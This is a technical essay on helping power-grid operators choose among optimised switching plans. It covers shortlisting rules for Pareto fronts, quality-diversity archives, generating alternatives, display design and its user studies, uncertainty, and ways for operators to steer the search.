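| Extremism monotonicity | A shown option with the most extreme value on an objective stays if that value becomes more extreme | yes | no | no |
| Standout consistency | The shortlist includes any option whose smallest lead over another exceeds every lead another has over it | no | no | yes |
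| Outlier consistency | A shortlist of two or more includes any option farther from all others than those are from each other | no | yes | no |

The failure of monotonicity is the strangest. Boehmer and Wittmann give an example with three options scored on three objectives, where higher is better: (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 1). The first and last are 5 apart, as far as any pair, so spread can pick them. If the last one improves to (0, 0, 1), it is 3 away from each of the others, which are 4 apart, so spread drops it. On a power grid, a developer who improved a plan could remove it from the operator's screen.

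Coverage and directed coverage can also fill two places on the shortlist with almost identical options, if each option is slightly closer to a different half of the set. Plans for a grid often differ only slightly, and an operator with five places would not want to give two of them to near-copies.

Boehmer and Wittmann consider these two axioms broadly desirable and the other three more a matter of taste. Extremism monotonicity is indeed questionable, because an option can become more extreme by getting worse. In their example for directed coverage, an option falls from (2, 0) to (2, −3), and the rule replaces it with (0, 1). That seems sensible, since a rise in loading from 118% to 150% should not put a plan without switching on the shortlist.

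No rule in the comparison meets more than two axioms, and none meets both of the broadly desirable ones. Whether another rule could do better remains open.

The best shortlist can also be hard to compute. All three rules have fast algorithms for two objectives, but Boehmer and Wittmann prove that with three or more the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This matters little for a single day on the grid. A computer can check all of the roughly 29 million ways to pick five of the 83 trade-offs. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to pick ten, but standard optimisation software, which Boehmer and Wittmann used on fronts of up to 200 options, may still find the best shortlist.

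The problem also becomes easier if each objective is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the loading stays below 100%. Four questions allow only 16 sets of answers, and at most six of those can be Pareto-optimal together. An operator could read six, but couldn't tell from the answers whether the loading was 99% or 80%.

Boehmer and Wittmann also compared the rules on 19 fronts, 13 from standard mathematical test problems and 6 from simulated robots trained on two objectives. The shortlists contained 5, 10 or 25% of the options. Measured by directed coverage, the shortlists from the other two rules were on average 1.5 to 2.5 times as bad as the best. On the robot fronts, the worst-covered option was about 3 to 5 times as far from the nearest shown option under directed coverage as under the coverage rule.

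Each rule scores best on its own measure by definition, so these figures show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is best. By hypervolume, all the shortlists were on average within 10% of the best, so a developer who checked only that measure would hardly notice the differences. Adding options to a shortlist improved its score a lot at first, then less and less. No people chose from the shortlists, so experiments are still needed to find out how many options a person can use well.

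### Keeping the best option of each kind

The rules so far compare options by their objective values. Developers can also group options by what they would do to the network. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika and colleagues describe methods for clustering by decisions and by objective values, and note that clusters that are good for one may not be good for the other. One method they cite therefore treats the two kinds of clustering as conflicting objectives and looks for a compromise.

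Quality-diversity algorithms build the grouping into the search. The developer defines kinds of option in advance, and the software keeps the best option it finds of each kind. MAP-Elites, a common algorithm of this type, stores these options in an archive divided into cells, one for each kind. It creates new options as other evolutionary searches do, scores each one, and finds the cell it belongs to. The new option enters if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the option already there, regardless of the scores in other cells.

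Westerbeck and colleagues use this algorithm in ToOp, a topology tool that planners at two European grid companies were evaluating in May 2026. A topology's cell depends on its number of disconnected lines (0 to 2), split substations (0 to 3) and reassignments of equipment to another busbar (0 to 45), which gives 3 × 4 × 46 = 552 cells. A simple topology with moderate relief can therefore survive even if a complicated one relieves the grid more.

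If cells were based only on the number of switching actions, the shortlist in the running example would keep A, B, C and D, and drop E because D is better in the same cell. If cells were also based on which substations each plan uses, E could have its own cell. Choosing the cells again requires judging which differences matter to operators.

An archive with hundreds of cells is too large to read through, so it needs further pruning. ToOp skips the full AC calculation for a topology if it has already checked a very similar one, if a simpler one performs about as well or better, or if the improvement is below a threshold. When no other candidates remain, it picks from the skipped ones at random. In one historical case, 133 topologies passed the AC check, and keeping only the best for each combination of splits and disconnections left 11.

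This case also shows why the most effective option may not be the most useful. Before any switching, the overload after the worst failures totaled 2,637 megawatts across all lines. The most effective topology reduced it to 905 megawatts with two disconnections and two split substations. Another reduced it to 918 megawatts with the disconnections alone. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler one, because the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors.

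A varied archive may also protect against errors in the score. *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026) ran ToOp's search on a 118-bus test grid in 50 congested situations and estimated what redispatch would cost with each resulting topology. When the search minimised the overload, its highest-scoring topology often made redispatch more expensive than with the original topology, but the archive often contained another that made it cheaper.

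However, none of the topologies found this way reduced the cost on a 793-bus grid. The tests also left out N-1 failures. A more varied archive is more likely to contain a good option, but finding that option still requires a better calculation.

### What a Pareto filter removes

A shortlist can include only the options that earlier filters have left. A strict Pareto filter, applied before any of these rules, removes two kinds of option that an operator might want.

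One kind has the same objective values as another option, like the millions of plans that share a point on TenneT's front. If the software keeps one plan per point, the operator never sees the others. The second case that Westerbeck and colleagues studied gives a smaller example. Three topologies reduced the total overload from 1,269 to 160 megawatts:

- one split substation and two disconnections;
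- two split substations and one disconnection;
- three split substations and no disconnection.

A filter based on the overload and the total number of splits and disconnections would rank the three plans equally, since each uses three of these measures. Westerbeck and colleagues write that the choice between splits and disconnections depends on the situation in the control room, including the operators' workload. If the software keeps several plans for each point, it could choose plans that share as few substations as possible.

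The other kind is slightly worse on the listed objectives but better for a concern outside the model, as with plan E and the maintenance crew. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that when a model omits important concerns, the best plan may be among those the model ranks as inferior. Adding objectives does not help with concerns that nobody can quantify or has thought to mention.

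Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, proposed using optimisation to find a few plans that perform well on the known objectives but differ greatly in what they would do. They demonstrated their method, Hop, Skip and Jump, on a land-use problem with several objectives. It works as follows:

1. Find a good first plan.
2. Set a target for each objective, usually somewhat worse than the best possible value.
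3. Among the plans that meet the targets, find the one that makes the least use of the elements in earlier plans.
4. Repeat until the new plans no longer differ much.

On the grid, the elements could be busbar couplers. Suppose the first plan is C, and the targets are a loading below 100% and at most three switching actions. Only C, D and E meet both targets. C and D both open a coupler at the substation where the crew is. If E shares no coupler with C, the method returns E next, even without data about the crew.

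In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (1981), Chang, Brill and Hopkins used the same method to decide where to build treatment plants and connecting sewers in a regional wastewater system, and how large to make them. They allowed annual costs up to 10% above the minimum, then 5%, and obtained three alternatives each time. They warn that measuring only how far each plan differs from the optimum may produce alternatives that resemble each other.

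Energy planners still use this approach. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) studies supply chains for fuels made with electricity and considers every design within 10% of the lowest cost. If $f$ is the cost and $x^*$ the cheapest design, the near-optimal designs are

$$W = \{x : f(x) \le (1 + 0.10)\, f(x^*)\}.$$

The study maps the boundary of this whole set because searching for a few alternatives might miss important ones. The mapping works because the problem is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Grid switching lacks this property because a coupler is either open or closed, with no position in between. A grid tool would have to search for separate alternatives, as Hop, Skip and Jump does.

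Somebody also has to decide how much worse an alternative may be. A 10% allowance makes sense for a cost, but applied to plan C's 97% loading, it would admit plans loaded to almost 107%. It would be safer to keep the loading limit fixed and allow an extra switching action or a few more hours away from the reference topology.

### Telling the operator what is missing

An interface can show these judgements by displaying the shortlisting rule and the number of omitted options. It can also show how much the omitted options could differ from those shown, in units that operators use. For example, if A and C are shown, every omitted Pareto-optimal plan is within one switching action and 12 percentage points of one of them. This limit is easier to check than a coverage score of 0.70.

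The interface should be designed with particular attention to limits. When A and D are on the screen, it might as well show plan C too, because a note that another plan stays below 100% with only two switching actions would take almost as much space as the plan itself.

Operators may also wonder why a familiar plan has disappeared. It could be dominated, too similar to a shown plan, or unsafe according to the AC calculation. The reason matters because an operator might still choose a dominated plan but should not choose an unsafe one. Many plans can fail the AC calculation. In one of the ToOp cases, only 16.9% of the candidates passed. About a quarter failed because they did not reduce the overload or because they increased the number of overloaded lines, and many others failed because the calculation did not reach a solution. The software could store the reason for each exclusion and show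 it when an operator looks up the plan.

A count of omitted options includes only those the search found. When the evolutionary search on TenneT's grid missed every plan below 100%, a count of omitted plans could not have included them. The interface should therefore also show whether the search was exact, and within which limits on switching and open couplers.

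## Showing the options on screen

If the screen shows only the value of each shortlisted option on each objective, the operator has to look up or guess the rest, including where to switch and by when. Research offers limited guidance on what else to show. Osika and colleagues found in their survey that much of the work on decision support relies on researchers' assumptions about what decision-makers need, or at best on anecdotes.

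### What an operator needs to read off

The table shows plans A to D again, with some of the details that a control room would need. All the figures are fictitious.

| Plan | Switching actions | N-1 loading | Compared with A | Forecasts above 100% | First action due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 118% | – | 100 of 100 | – |
| B | 1 | 103% | 1 more action, 15 points lower | 71 of 100 | 08:30 |
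| C | 2 | 97% | 2 more actions, 21 points lower | 29 of 100 | 08:30 |
| D | 3 | 85% | 3 more actions, 33 points lower | 0 of 100 | 07:45 |

The values are in working units, such as per cent of a line's limit, because a rescaled loading of 0.36 would mean nothing to an operator. The fourth column compares each plan with A, which leaves the grid as it is. If plan B were already running, the column should compare each plan with B instead, and C would then take one more action and lower the loading by 6 points.

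The fifth column comes from recalculating each plan for 100 versions of the forecast. Under the single forecast, C meets the loading limit and B does not. Across the 100 versions, C fails to meet it in 29 and B in 71, so C is much more likely to meet the limit but not certain to.

The last column shows when each option expires. Option D must start 45 minutes before the others because one of its switches needs staff on site. An operator who waits for a new forecast at 08:00 gives up D, and the screen should then mark it as unavailable.

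There is some evidence that users want information like this. For *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Uziel (2020) asked 40 people who had just chosen between computed ship routes what they would add to the software. Twenty-one made substantive suggestions. The most common complaint about the data was that the ship's speed was missing. Some wanted to know how confident the software was in each route's figures, or to see how each route differed from a default one, such as being 150 nautical miles longer. Others asked for the weather on the map. Nobody tested whether these additions would improve the choices. A default route, for instance, might make the routes easier to compare but also lead people to choose the default more often than they should.

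### Four ways to show the same plans

A table is the fastest way to look up an exact value, such as the loading after plan C, but patterns take longer to see. A reader has to do two subtractions to notice that the second switching action lowers the loading much less than the first. Colouring the cells turns the table into a heat map, which makes weak values easy to spot. GridOptions colours its table this way, with warning thresholds. Without a threshold, an even colour scale from 85% to 118% would give 97% and 103% similar shades, although only 103% is an overload.

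In a scatter plot with switching actions on the horizontal axis and loading on the vertical axis, plan A is at the top left and plan D at the bottom right. A horizontal line at 100% loading separates A and B from C and D. Loading drops steeply from A to B, slightly from B to C, and steeply again from C to D, so an operator can see at once how much one more switching action would reduce it.

This works well for two objectives, but $m$ objectives require $m(m-1)/2$ plots, one for each pair (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019, *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation*). That makes 6 plots for four objectives and 10 for the five in GridOptions, and the operator has to find the same plan in each.

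Plots of two objectives at a time can also mislead. *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025), a study of how to grow silicon crystals, warns that most solutions look dominated in such plots even when they are not. For example, plans C and D both beat plan E (three switching actions, 99%) in the scatter plot. But if E spent only 4 hours away from the reference topology, while C spent 15 and D spent 18, E would be Pareto-optimal on all three objectives together and still look dominated in the plot.

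Parallel coordinates show all the objectives in one chart, with a vertical axis for each objective and a line for each option. For plans A to D, the left axis shows switching actions, from 0 at the bottom to 3 at the top, and the right axis shows loading, from 85% to 118%. Lower is better on both. A's line climbs from the bottom left to the top right, and D's falls from the top left to the bottom right. B's line starts a third of the way up and rises a little, while C's starts two thirds of the way up and falls. Every pair of lines crosses, because the plan with fewer switching actions always leaves the higher loading. Plan E is dominated by C, so its line would stay above C's all the way across.

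A scatter plot is easier to read for two objectives, but parallel coordinates are useful for more because each new objective adds only one axis. An operator can set limits on several axes, such as loading below 100% and at most 12 hours from the reference topology, and the software can fade the line for every option that breaks a limit. This makes the chart the fastest way to find options that meet several limits at once.

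The order of the axes matters because a reader can directly compare only neighbouring ones. With five axes, only 4 of the 10 pairs are neighbours. Gao and colleagues describe a method that places strongly conflicting objectives side by side, where crossing lines show the trade-off.

Too many lines make the chart unreadable. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes an example with 50 solutions, most of which are impossible to tell apart. The exact front for TenneT's congested day has 83 solutions. Software can highlight the best option for each objective, but Osika and colleagues point out that these extremes may not be the most suitable.

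*Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots* (2025) uses colour instead. The software shows a map of small radar charts, with one spoke per objective, and the user picks a chart whose balance they like. The software derives weights from this choice and uses them to colour the lines. This could help someone explore all 83 trade-offs. However, if the colour reflects a weighted sum, plan C could never have the best colour.

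All of these charts show a plan's results, but not the substations where the operator has to carry it out. A diagram of the network is the fastest way to check whether a plan involves the substation where a crew is working. The diagram can also mark the couplers to open and the line with the highest loading after a failure. A plan with two topology changes needs at most three diagrams, one for each topology. To compare two plans, the software could place their diagrams side by side and highlight only the differences.

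Gao and colleagues compared six display methods on standard test problems and concluded that none gives a complete picture. They judged the plots themselves rather than testing them with users, but their conclusion also holds for the four forms above. A control room should therefore link these forms, so that selecting plan C in the table highlights its point in the scatter plot and its couplers in the diagram. According to Osika and colleagues, most current tools lack such links.

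### Which form helps people choose

Experiments with users have found smaller differences between displays than their appearance might suggest. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, had people choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a matrix of scatter plots or a tabular display. They first gave participants simple reading tasks to make sure everyone understood the display. No holiday is objectively correct, so they measured accuracy by how well each choice matched the preferences the person had reported. The three displays were similar on most measures, but people decided faster with the tabular display.

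*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps, parallel coordinates, scatter plots and radar charts. People were faster with heat maps, and no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. People may also consider only a limited number of objectives, however many the chart contains. If so, adding a sixth column to an operator's screen might only lead the operator to ignore one of the others.

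In a 2013 experiment, Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues found parallel coordinates more effective than a plain table (*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids*). This need not contradict the finding by Dimara and colleagues, since a well-designed tabular display can offer more than rows of numbers. Participants who often used charts did better in the experiment by Dy and colleagues, so operators who use the same screen every day could learn a chart that is too hard for a first-time user.

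These results support starting with a table and adding other views for questions that take people a long time to answer from the table. They are weaker evidence for control rooms, where the operator knows the network well and a bad choice can cause a power cut.

NESO's *Future Operator Console* project may provide evidence from control rooms. The £400,000 project, planned to run from September 2024 to September 2026, is developing display guidelines and testing alternatives in a virtual-reality control room. It also plans work on showing uncertainty and on decision-making with different displays. NESO hoped to run the first experiment, on how operators detect and interpret alerts, in autumn 2025. The project page has no experimental results so far.

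### Choosing between ship routes

Uziel's thesis comes closer to an operator's task because the options were Pareto-optimal plans for a vehicle. The participants used TMPLAR, a US Navy planning tool that computes ship routes with different trade-offs between objectives such as time, fuel and distance. All 40 were students at the Naval Postgraduate School, mostly from the Marine Corps and the Navy, and were not required to have route-planning experience.

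Each participant used one of three displays for 5 practice scenarios and 60 recorded ones. The simplest had a map and a table with the best value for each attribute in bold. The second added curves showing how likely different outcomes were, such as different amounts of fuel, based on simulations of the weather and sea. The third also plotted the Pareto front of fuel against distance. There was no time limit. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked and how wide their pupils were, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort.

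| Display | Participants | Mean time per choice | Mean pupil diameter | Gaze fixations on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and table | 14 | 30.2 s | 3.45 mm | 78% |
| Plus probability curves | 13 | 25.8 s | 3.22 mm | 68% |
| Plus Pareto plot | 12 | 39.4 s | 3.61 mm | 50% |

(The participant numbers are for the decision times, and the eye-tracking results for the table come from slightly fewer people.)

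The participants with the Pareto plot took significantly longer than either of the other groups. Part of the delay may come from having to click on groups of routes in the plot before the details appeared in the table. The difference between the two simpler displays could easily be due to chance. Even with the Pareto plot on the screen, the table received half of the fixations and 60% of the clicks.

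Uziel concludes that the second display caused the least mental effort, but the evidence for this is weak. The statistical test treats about 103,000 pupil readings as independent, although they come from at most 40 people. Pupil size also varies between people and with the brightness of the screen. The group with the second display reported more experience in planning routes than the others. Uziel argues that this did not affect the results because the study did not score the quality of the routes, but experience could well affect speed and effort. The lack of a score is also a limitation in itself, because people can choose a bad route quickly and easily.

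Confidence in the chosen routes was almost the same for all three displays, at 5.8 to 6.0 out of 7. (The thesis's conclusions call the differences significant, but its own analysis found that they were not.)

The range of options had a clearer effect. When all the routes were within one standard deviation of the mean fuel use, participants took 24.7 seconds per choice. When they saw the full range, they took 38.8 seconds and were slightly less confident. Uziel suggests making the narrow range the default. That would save time but hide the most economical routes along with the most wasteful ones.

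*Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing* (Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with this kind of system. The first compared forms of graphical support and appears to be the one in the thesis, whose author also co-wrote this paper. The second varied time pressure. The researchers conclude that a mix of tables and graphics lowers cognitive load if people have enough time to decide.

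If the first experiment is indeed Uziel's, this finding does not mean that more graphics are better, because load was lowest with a moderate mix and highest with the fullest one. Operators planning the next day have time to use a mixed display. When an overload needs action within minutes, opening with a short table and leaving the graphics one click away would be safer.

Macesker and colleagues also modelled how the participants decided. The participants' rule of thumb for trading off the objectives depended on the scenario. They also gave a lot of weight to some features that the planning algorithm included only indirectly, through its costs. A screen should therefore show such features separately, even if the software has already included them in a total. On the grid, one such feature might be the number of substations that need staff on site.

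### How reliable the figures are

A forecast on the screen looks just as reliable at ten hours old as at one. The cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, is an extreme example of the danger. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Seeing or Believing?* (2026), those on board relied on outdated forecast graphics when more recent and accurate text warnings were available. The article attributes such mistakes partly to people's preference for pictures. An operator's screen should show the time of the forecast next to the plans and mark every figure that depends on an old forecast.

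A range can show how far the result might differ from the forecast, but ranges are easy to misread when several plans depend on the same weather. In the example, loading might fall between 94 and 112% under plan B and between 88 and 106% under plan C in 90 of the 100 forecasts. If extra solar power raises the loading equally under both plans, C stays 6 points lower in every forecast, even though the overlap suggests that it could turn out worse than B. The software should therefore calculate the difference between the plans for each forecast and show the range of those differences as well.

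Operators probably would not study a probability curve. In Uziel's experiment, the curves received only 12 to 14% of the fixations and almost no clicks. Participants had to click on tabs to see the curves for other attributes, so hardly anyone can have looked beyond the first attribute. A count in the table, such as "29 of 100 forecasts above 100%", is easier to use.

Such a count makes sense only with enough past data to estimate probabilities. Osika and colleagues distinguish this from deep uncertainty, where no reliable probabilities exist. A solar park that opened last week has no record of forecast errors, so a count out of 100 would look more precise than it is. The screen could instead show a few named scenarios without probabilities. For example, plan C might reach 97% with the declared output, 104% if the new park produced at full power, and 109% if a nearby factory also shut down.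 Osika and colleagues describe an adapted heat map that compares solutions on every objective in every scenario. For an operator with four plans and three scenarios, a small table of loadings would be enough.

### Showing how a policy behaves

A plan for tomorrow fits in one row of a table, but a row of averages is not enough for a policy. Two fictitious policies might have these results on the same 200 simulated days:

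| Result | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average N-1 loading | 91% | 92% |
| Range for the middle 90% of days | 82–106% | 84–98% |
| Worst day | 124% | 99% |
| Days above 100% | 12 | 0 |
| Average switching actions per day | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By the averages alone, policy 1 dominates policy 2. The other rows show that it sometimes causes serious overloads, but not when or why.

An operator needs to see how the policies act in particular situations. A short selection of such situations is called a policy summary. It could start with a few typical days, such as a cloudy weekday, a sunny Sunday and a day with a line out for maintenance, and show each policy's actions as a plan for that day. The operator can then judge these plans like any others.

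Typical days may look the same under both policies, so the summary should also include situations where the policies differ. The software can run both on the same days, find those on which they act differently, and list them with the largest difference in loading first. In the example, the policies act alike on 120 cloudy days. On 68 sunny days with every line in service, policy 1 splits a different substation from policy 2 and keeps the loading 7 points lower. On the remaining 12 days, which are sunny but have a line out for maintenance, policy 1 splits the same substation as on the 68 days and causes an overload. An operator who sees this could use policy 1 on most days and switch to policy 2 during maintenance, which is better than using either for the whole year.

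The number of days in each group matters as much as the examples. A summary that showed only the largest differences would suggest that the policies rarely agree, although they act alike on 60% of the days. Any summary is also limited to the conditions the simulator contains. If none of the 200 days had a line out, policy 1 would look better throughout.

Another way to explain a policy is to show which information it responds to. Osika and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Quinn and colleagues, who analysed release policies for four reservoirs over 1,000 simulated years. For each reservoir, they calculated which information most influenced the release at different times of the year. The same analysis might show that policy 1 responds to the solar forecast but hardly at all to a line being out of service, which would explain its 12 bad days. As of their 2023 survey, Osika and colleagues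 knew of no other work on how solutions and their trade-offs behave over time.

### Showing every safe manoeuvre

Software can sometimes display the whole range of safe actions instead of a list. Researchers have developed such displays for air traffic controllers. The display draws a ring around an aircraft, with headings around the circle and speeds measured outwards from the centre. It shades every combination of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another one, and the controller can choose from the unshaded area.

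To see how the shading works, take two aircraft 40 nautical miles apart, flying straight towards each other at the same height and at 480 knots each. They must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If one of them turns by an angle $\theta$ and the other continues straight ahead, the closest distance between them is

$$d = 40 \sin(\theta / 2).$$

The closest distance between the aircraft is at least 5 nautical miles when the turn is about 14.4 degrees or more, so at 480 knots the shaded area extends roughly 14 degrees to either side of the current heading. The aircraft approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, so after 75 seconds they are only 20 nautical miles apart and the turn has to be at least 29 degrees. As the shaded area widens, the controller can see how quickly the easy solutions are disappearing.

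A list might offer only turns of 15 degrees to the left or right. The display shows that 25 degrees to the right would also work, which is useful if a thunderstorm blocks the smaller turn. It also lets the controller quickly check a machine's advice, since a recommended heading inside the shaded area is visibly wrong.

The unshaded area is safe only if the calculation's assumptions hold, including that the aircraft turns instantly and the other aircraft keeps its course. The display also doesn't show the trade-offs between safe actions. Turns of 15 and 60 degrees both avoid the conflict, but the larger one takes the aircraft much further off its route. The display could show this by colouring each safe heading according to the delay it causes.

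A reservoir operator could see the range of releases that keeps the water level within its limits. A grid operator cannot have quite the same picture, because topologies are not continuous as headings are, but could see a range of switching times. If plan C's second coupler can open at any time between 08:30 and 10:15 without an overload, a bar across those hours would be more useful than a single time, because the operator could fit the action around the crew's work.

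## Letting the operator change the search

A well-chosen, clearly displayed shortlist can still lack the plan an operator needs, because the search did not have all the facts. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching. Optimisation software can include only four of them directly: current and voltage limits in the company's own grid, the same limits in neighbouring grids, the need to keep the grid connected, and planned equipment outages. The other ten include staff availability, switch wear, the work of checking an unfamiliar topology, and whether today's switching fits with switching planned for later. An operator often knows these things or can find them out with a phone call.

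Even when software can handle a constraint, somebody has to enter the data. In the running example, suppose that only plan D uses a certain substation, which is under maintenance, and that nobody entered the maintenance schedule. The operator rules out the substation and runs the search again. The software replaces D with D′, which also needs three switching actions but lowers the loading only to 92%. D′ was missing from the first set because D dominated it.

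| Plan | Switching actions | N-1 loading | Gain from the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 118% | – |
| B | 1 | 103% | 15 points |
| C | 2 | 97% | 6 points |
| D′ | 3 | 92% | 5 points |

The operator now has to compare the plans again, because the third action lowers the loading by 5 percentage points instead of 12. Someone who would have chosen D may now prefer C. The difference between D and D′ also shows that the maintenance reduces the margin by 7 points. If the work can wait a day, the operator may want to call the maintenance planner before settling for D′.

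The change also lets a weighted sum select C, which it could not do before at any weight. If each switching action adds $w$ points to the loading, C scores $97 + 2w$, B scores $103 + w$ and D′ scores $92 + 3w$, and the lowest score wins. C scores lower than D′ when $w$ is above 5 and lower than B when $w$ is below 6, so it wins for any weight between 5 and 6. At 5.5, for example, C scores 108 and both B and D′ score 108.5.

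Keeping the old weight after such a change can be risky. With $w = 8$, the software originally recommended D, at 85%. Once the operator rules out a substation, D is no longer available, and the same weight leads the software to recommend B, which leaves an overload at 103%.

### Ways to steer the search

The simplest control is a slider for the weights. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) built one in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*. It runs from 0, for redispatch only, to 1, for switching only, and the operator can move it without retraining the agent. They tested five settings on about 245 congested days in a simulated grid with 118 substations.

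| Setting | Switching, relative to switching only | Redispatch, relative to redispatch only | Remaining overload, relative to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.68% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 95.7% | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 56.6% | 20.4% | 0.39% |
| 0.75 | 84.6% | 3.4% | 0.37% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5.20% |

Moving the slider through its first quarter changes very little, while the second quarter removes three quarters of the redispatch. The last quarter removes only the final 3.4% and leaves 14 times as much overload. An operator could not guess this from the numbers on the slider, so the interface should show the expected switching, redispatch and overload at each position.

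Operators can also name a target value for each objective. Together, these targets form a reference point, and the software looks for the plan that comes closest to meeting all of them. A common formula gives each plan $x$ this score, where lower is better:

$$s(x) = \max_k \lambda_k \,(f_k(x) - r_k) + \rho \sum_k \lambda_k \,(f_k(x) - r_k)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the plan's value on objective $k$, $r_k$ is the target, and $\lambda_k$ converts the objectives to a common scale. The first part of the formula is the plan's worst miss. The second part uses a very small $\rho$, such as 0.001, to separate plans with the same worst miss.

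Suppose the operator asks for two switching actions and a loading of 95%, and one switching action counts as much as 10 percentage points of loading.

| Plan | Switching miss × 10 | Loading miss | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 23 | 23 |
| B | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D′ | 10 | −3 | 10 |

The software returns C, which misses the loading target by 2 points. If the operator wants a wider margin and changes that target to 85%, C's worst miss grows to 12. D′ still has a worst miss of 10, from its extra switching action, so the software returns D′ instead.

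An advantage of targets over weights is that the first reference point would have returned C even while D was still available, when no weight could. With a small enough $\rho$, an operator can reach any Pareto-optimal trade-off by choosing suitable targets. But the software may return an option that misses a target. If the operator asks for one switching action and 95%, B misses by 8 points and C by 10, so the software returns B despite its overload. The operator should therefore set the 100% limit separately.

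An operator who already has a plan on the screen may find it easier to say which objective can get worse. Starting from C, the operator might accept one more switching action in return for a lower loading. The software then minimises the loading with at most three actions and returns D′. If the operator instead lets the loading rise to 104% to save an action, the software returns B. This is the limit method, with the limits set relative to the current plan.

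With more objectives, the operator has to say which ones must not get worse. Suppose C spends 15 hours away from the reference topology, D′ spends 18, and the operator allows no increase. The software then finds nothing better than C. This is useful because the operator can then decide whether D′'s wider margin is worth three more hours.

### Locking and editing parts of a plan

Some knowledge concerns a particular action, and it is more natural to lock or forbid that action than to change a weight or target. Gardner and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, built a prototype for this. In Germany, software already optimises redispatch and some other measures, but people still choose most switching actions from experience. The prototype shows the topology for each hour in a grid of checkboxes, and the operator can set each hour to one of three modes:

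- static, which keeps the current topology;
- selective, which lets the software choose among the topologies the operator has ticked;
- full, which lets it choose any topology on its precomputed list.

The operator can also open a substation drawing and click on a line or transformer to move it to another busbar. This creates a topology that was not on the list. The software reuses most of its earlier input and recalculates the time-consuming flow sensitivities only for edited topologies.

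Gardner and colleagues tried the method on a 120-bus test grid modelled on the German grid expected in 2037. They looked at 12 hours on a late December day. The optimisation minimised the cost of congestion measures, with an extra penalty for cutting renewable output. Allowing switching reduced this total by 47.3%, but the schedule needed 76 switching actions. From the sixth hour on, it kept alternating between two topologies, numbers 28 and 46. Gardner and colleagues did not expect operators to accept it and revised it as follows:

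1. They kept topology 28 from the sixth hour onwards in one run and topology 46 in another. Neither run raised the total by more than 0.5%, and 46 was slightly better.
2. They locked topology 46 for those hours and extended it to the fifth hour. They also locked topology 48, which the software had chosen for the second and third hours, for the first hour.
3. They edited topology 48 so that one substation had the same layout as in the other topologies. This avoided three busbar reassignments.
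4. They recalculated the redispatch and other measures for the finished schedule.

The new schedule needed 10 switching actions instead of 76, and the total was only 0.2% worse. The topology changed once instead of nine times. But all 10 actions now fall between the third and fourth hours, which could be a lot of work at once. The count also leaves out any switching at the start and end of the 12 hours.

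Most of this improvement does not require an operator. The original optimisation had no objective for switching, so it changed topology for tiny savings. A limit on the number of changes, like the one Groeneveld and colleagues used for TenneT's grid, would probably have removed most of the alternation. The edited topology is better evidence for human input, because the software could not have chosen the final schedule.

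The trial also shows why an operator should check the whole schedule after a revision. The cost in the seventh hour fell considerably, although its topology stayed the same. Power plants can change their output only gradually, so a change in one hour affects what they can do in others.

The prototype still lacks some information needed for safe editing. It shows flows in normal operation but not after the worst failures, and it does not show short-circuit currents. Gardner and colleagues do not report how long each revision took or any test with control-room operators.

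### Real time, intraday and day-ahead

How much the operator can practically steer the search depends on how soon they must act. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a different way of working for each of three time frames. As congestion approaches, forecasts become more certain, but the operator has less time to act.

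| Time frame | Operator's steps | Software's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Checks existing plans, limits the new search to a region and to less than five minutes, chooses a plan | Reports the failure and its urgency, runs the search, shows the trade-offs | One plan |
| Intraday | Fixes a substation layout that works well, asks for additions, adopts a set of plans | Shows the expected congestion, searches around the fixed parts, repeats the search with new forecasts, warns when the plans no longer suffice | Staggered plans |
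| Day-ahead | Picks forecasts that differ, asks for plans for each, asks how they perform under the other forecast, waits | Shows the forecasts, runs the searches, tests the plans across forecasts | Families of plans |

In the real-time case, an element has failed unexpectedly. The operator already has plans from an N-1 calculation, but the next failure would be the second, so the software has to check the plans against two failures (N-2), using the latest data. Limiting the search to one region can save a lot of time. A grid with 30 couplers has 4,526 topologies with at most three open, while a region with 8 has 93. But the best remedy may lie outside the region.

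Koster and colleagues did not build this search, so it is unknown whether five minutes would be enough on TenneT's grid. The assistant that Fuxjäger and colleagues built for their simulated grid produced a ranked list of actions in less than three seconds. The operator can test each action in a load-flow simulation before confirming one. The assistant's speed makes a fast response plausible, but a search on a real grid model may take much longer.

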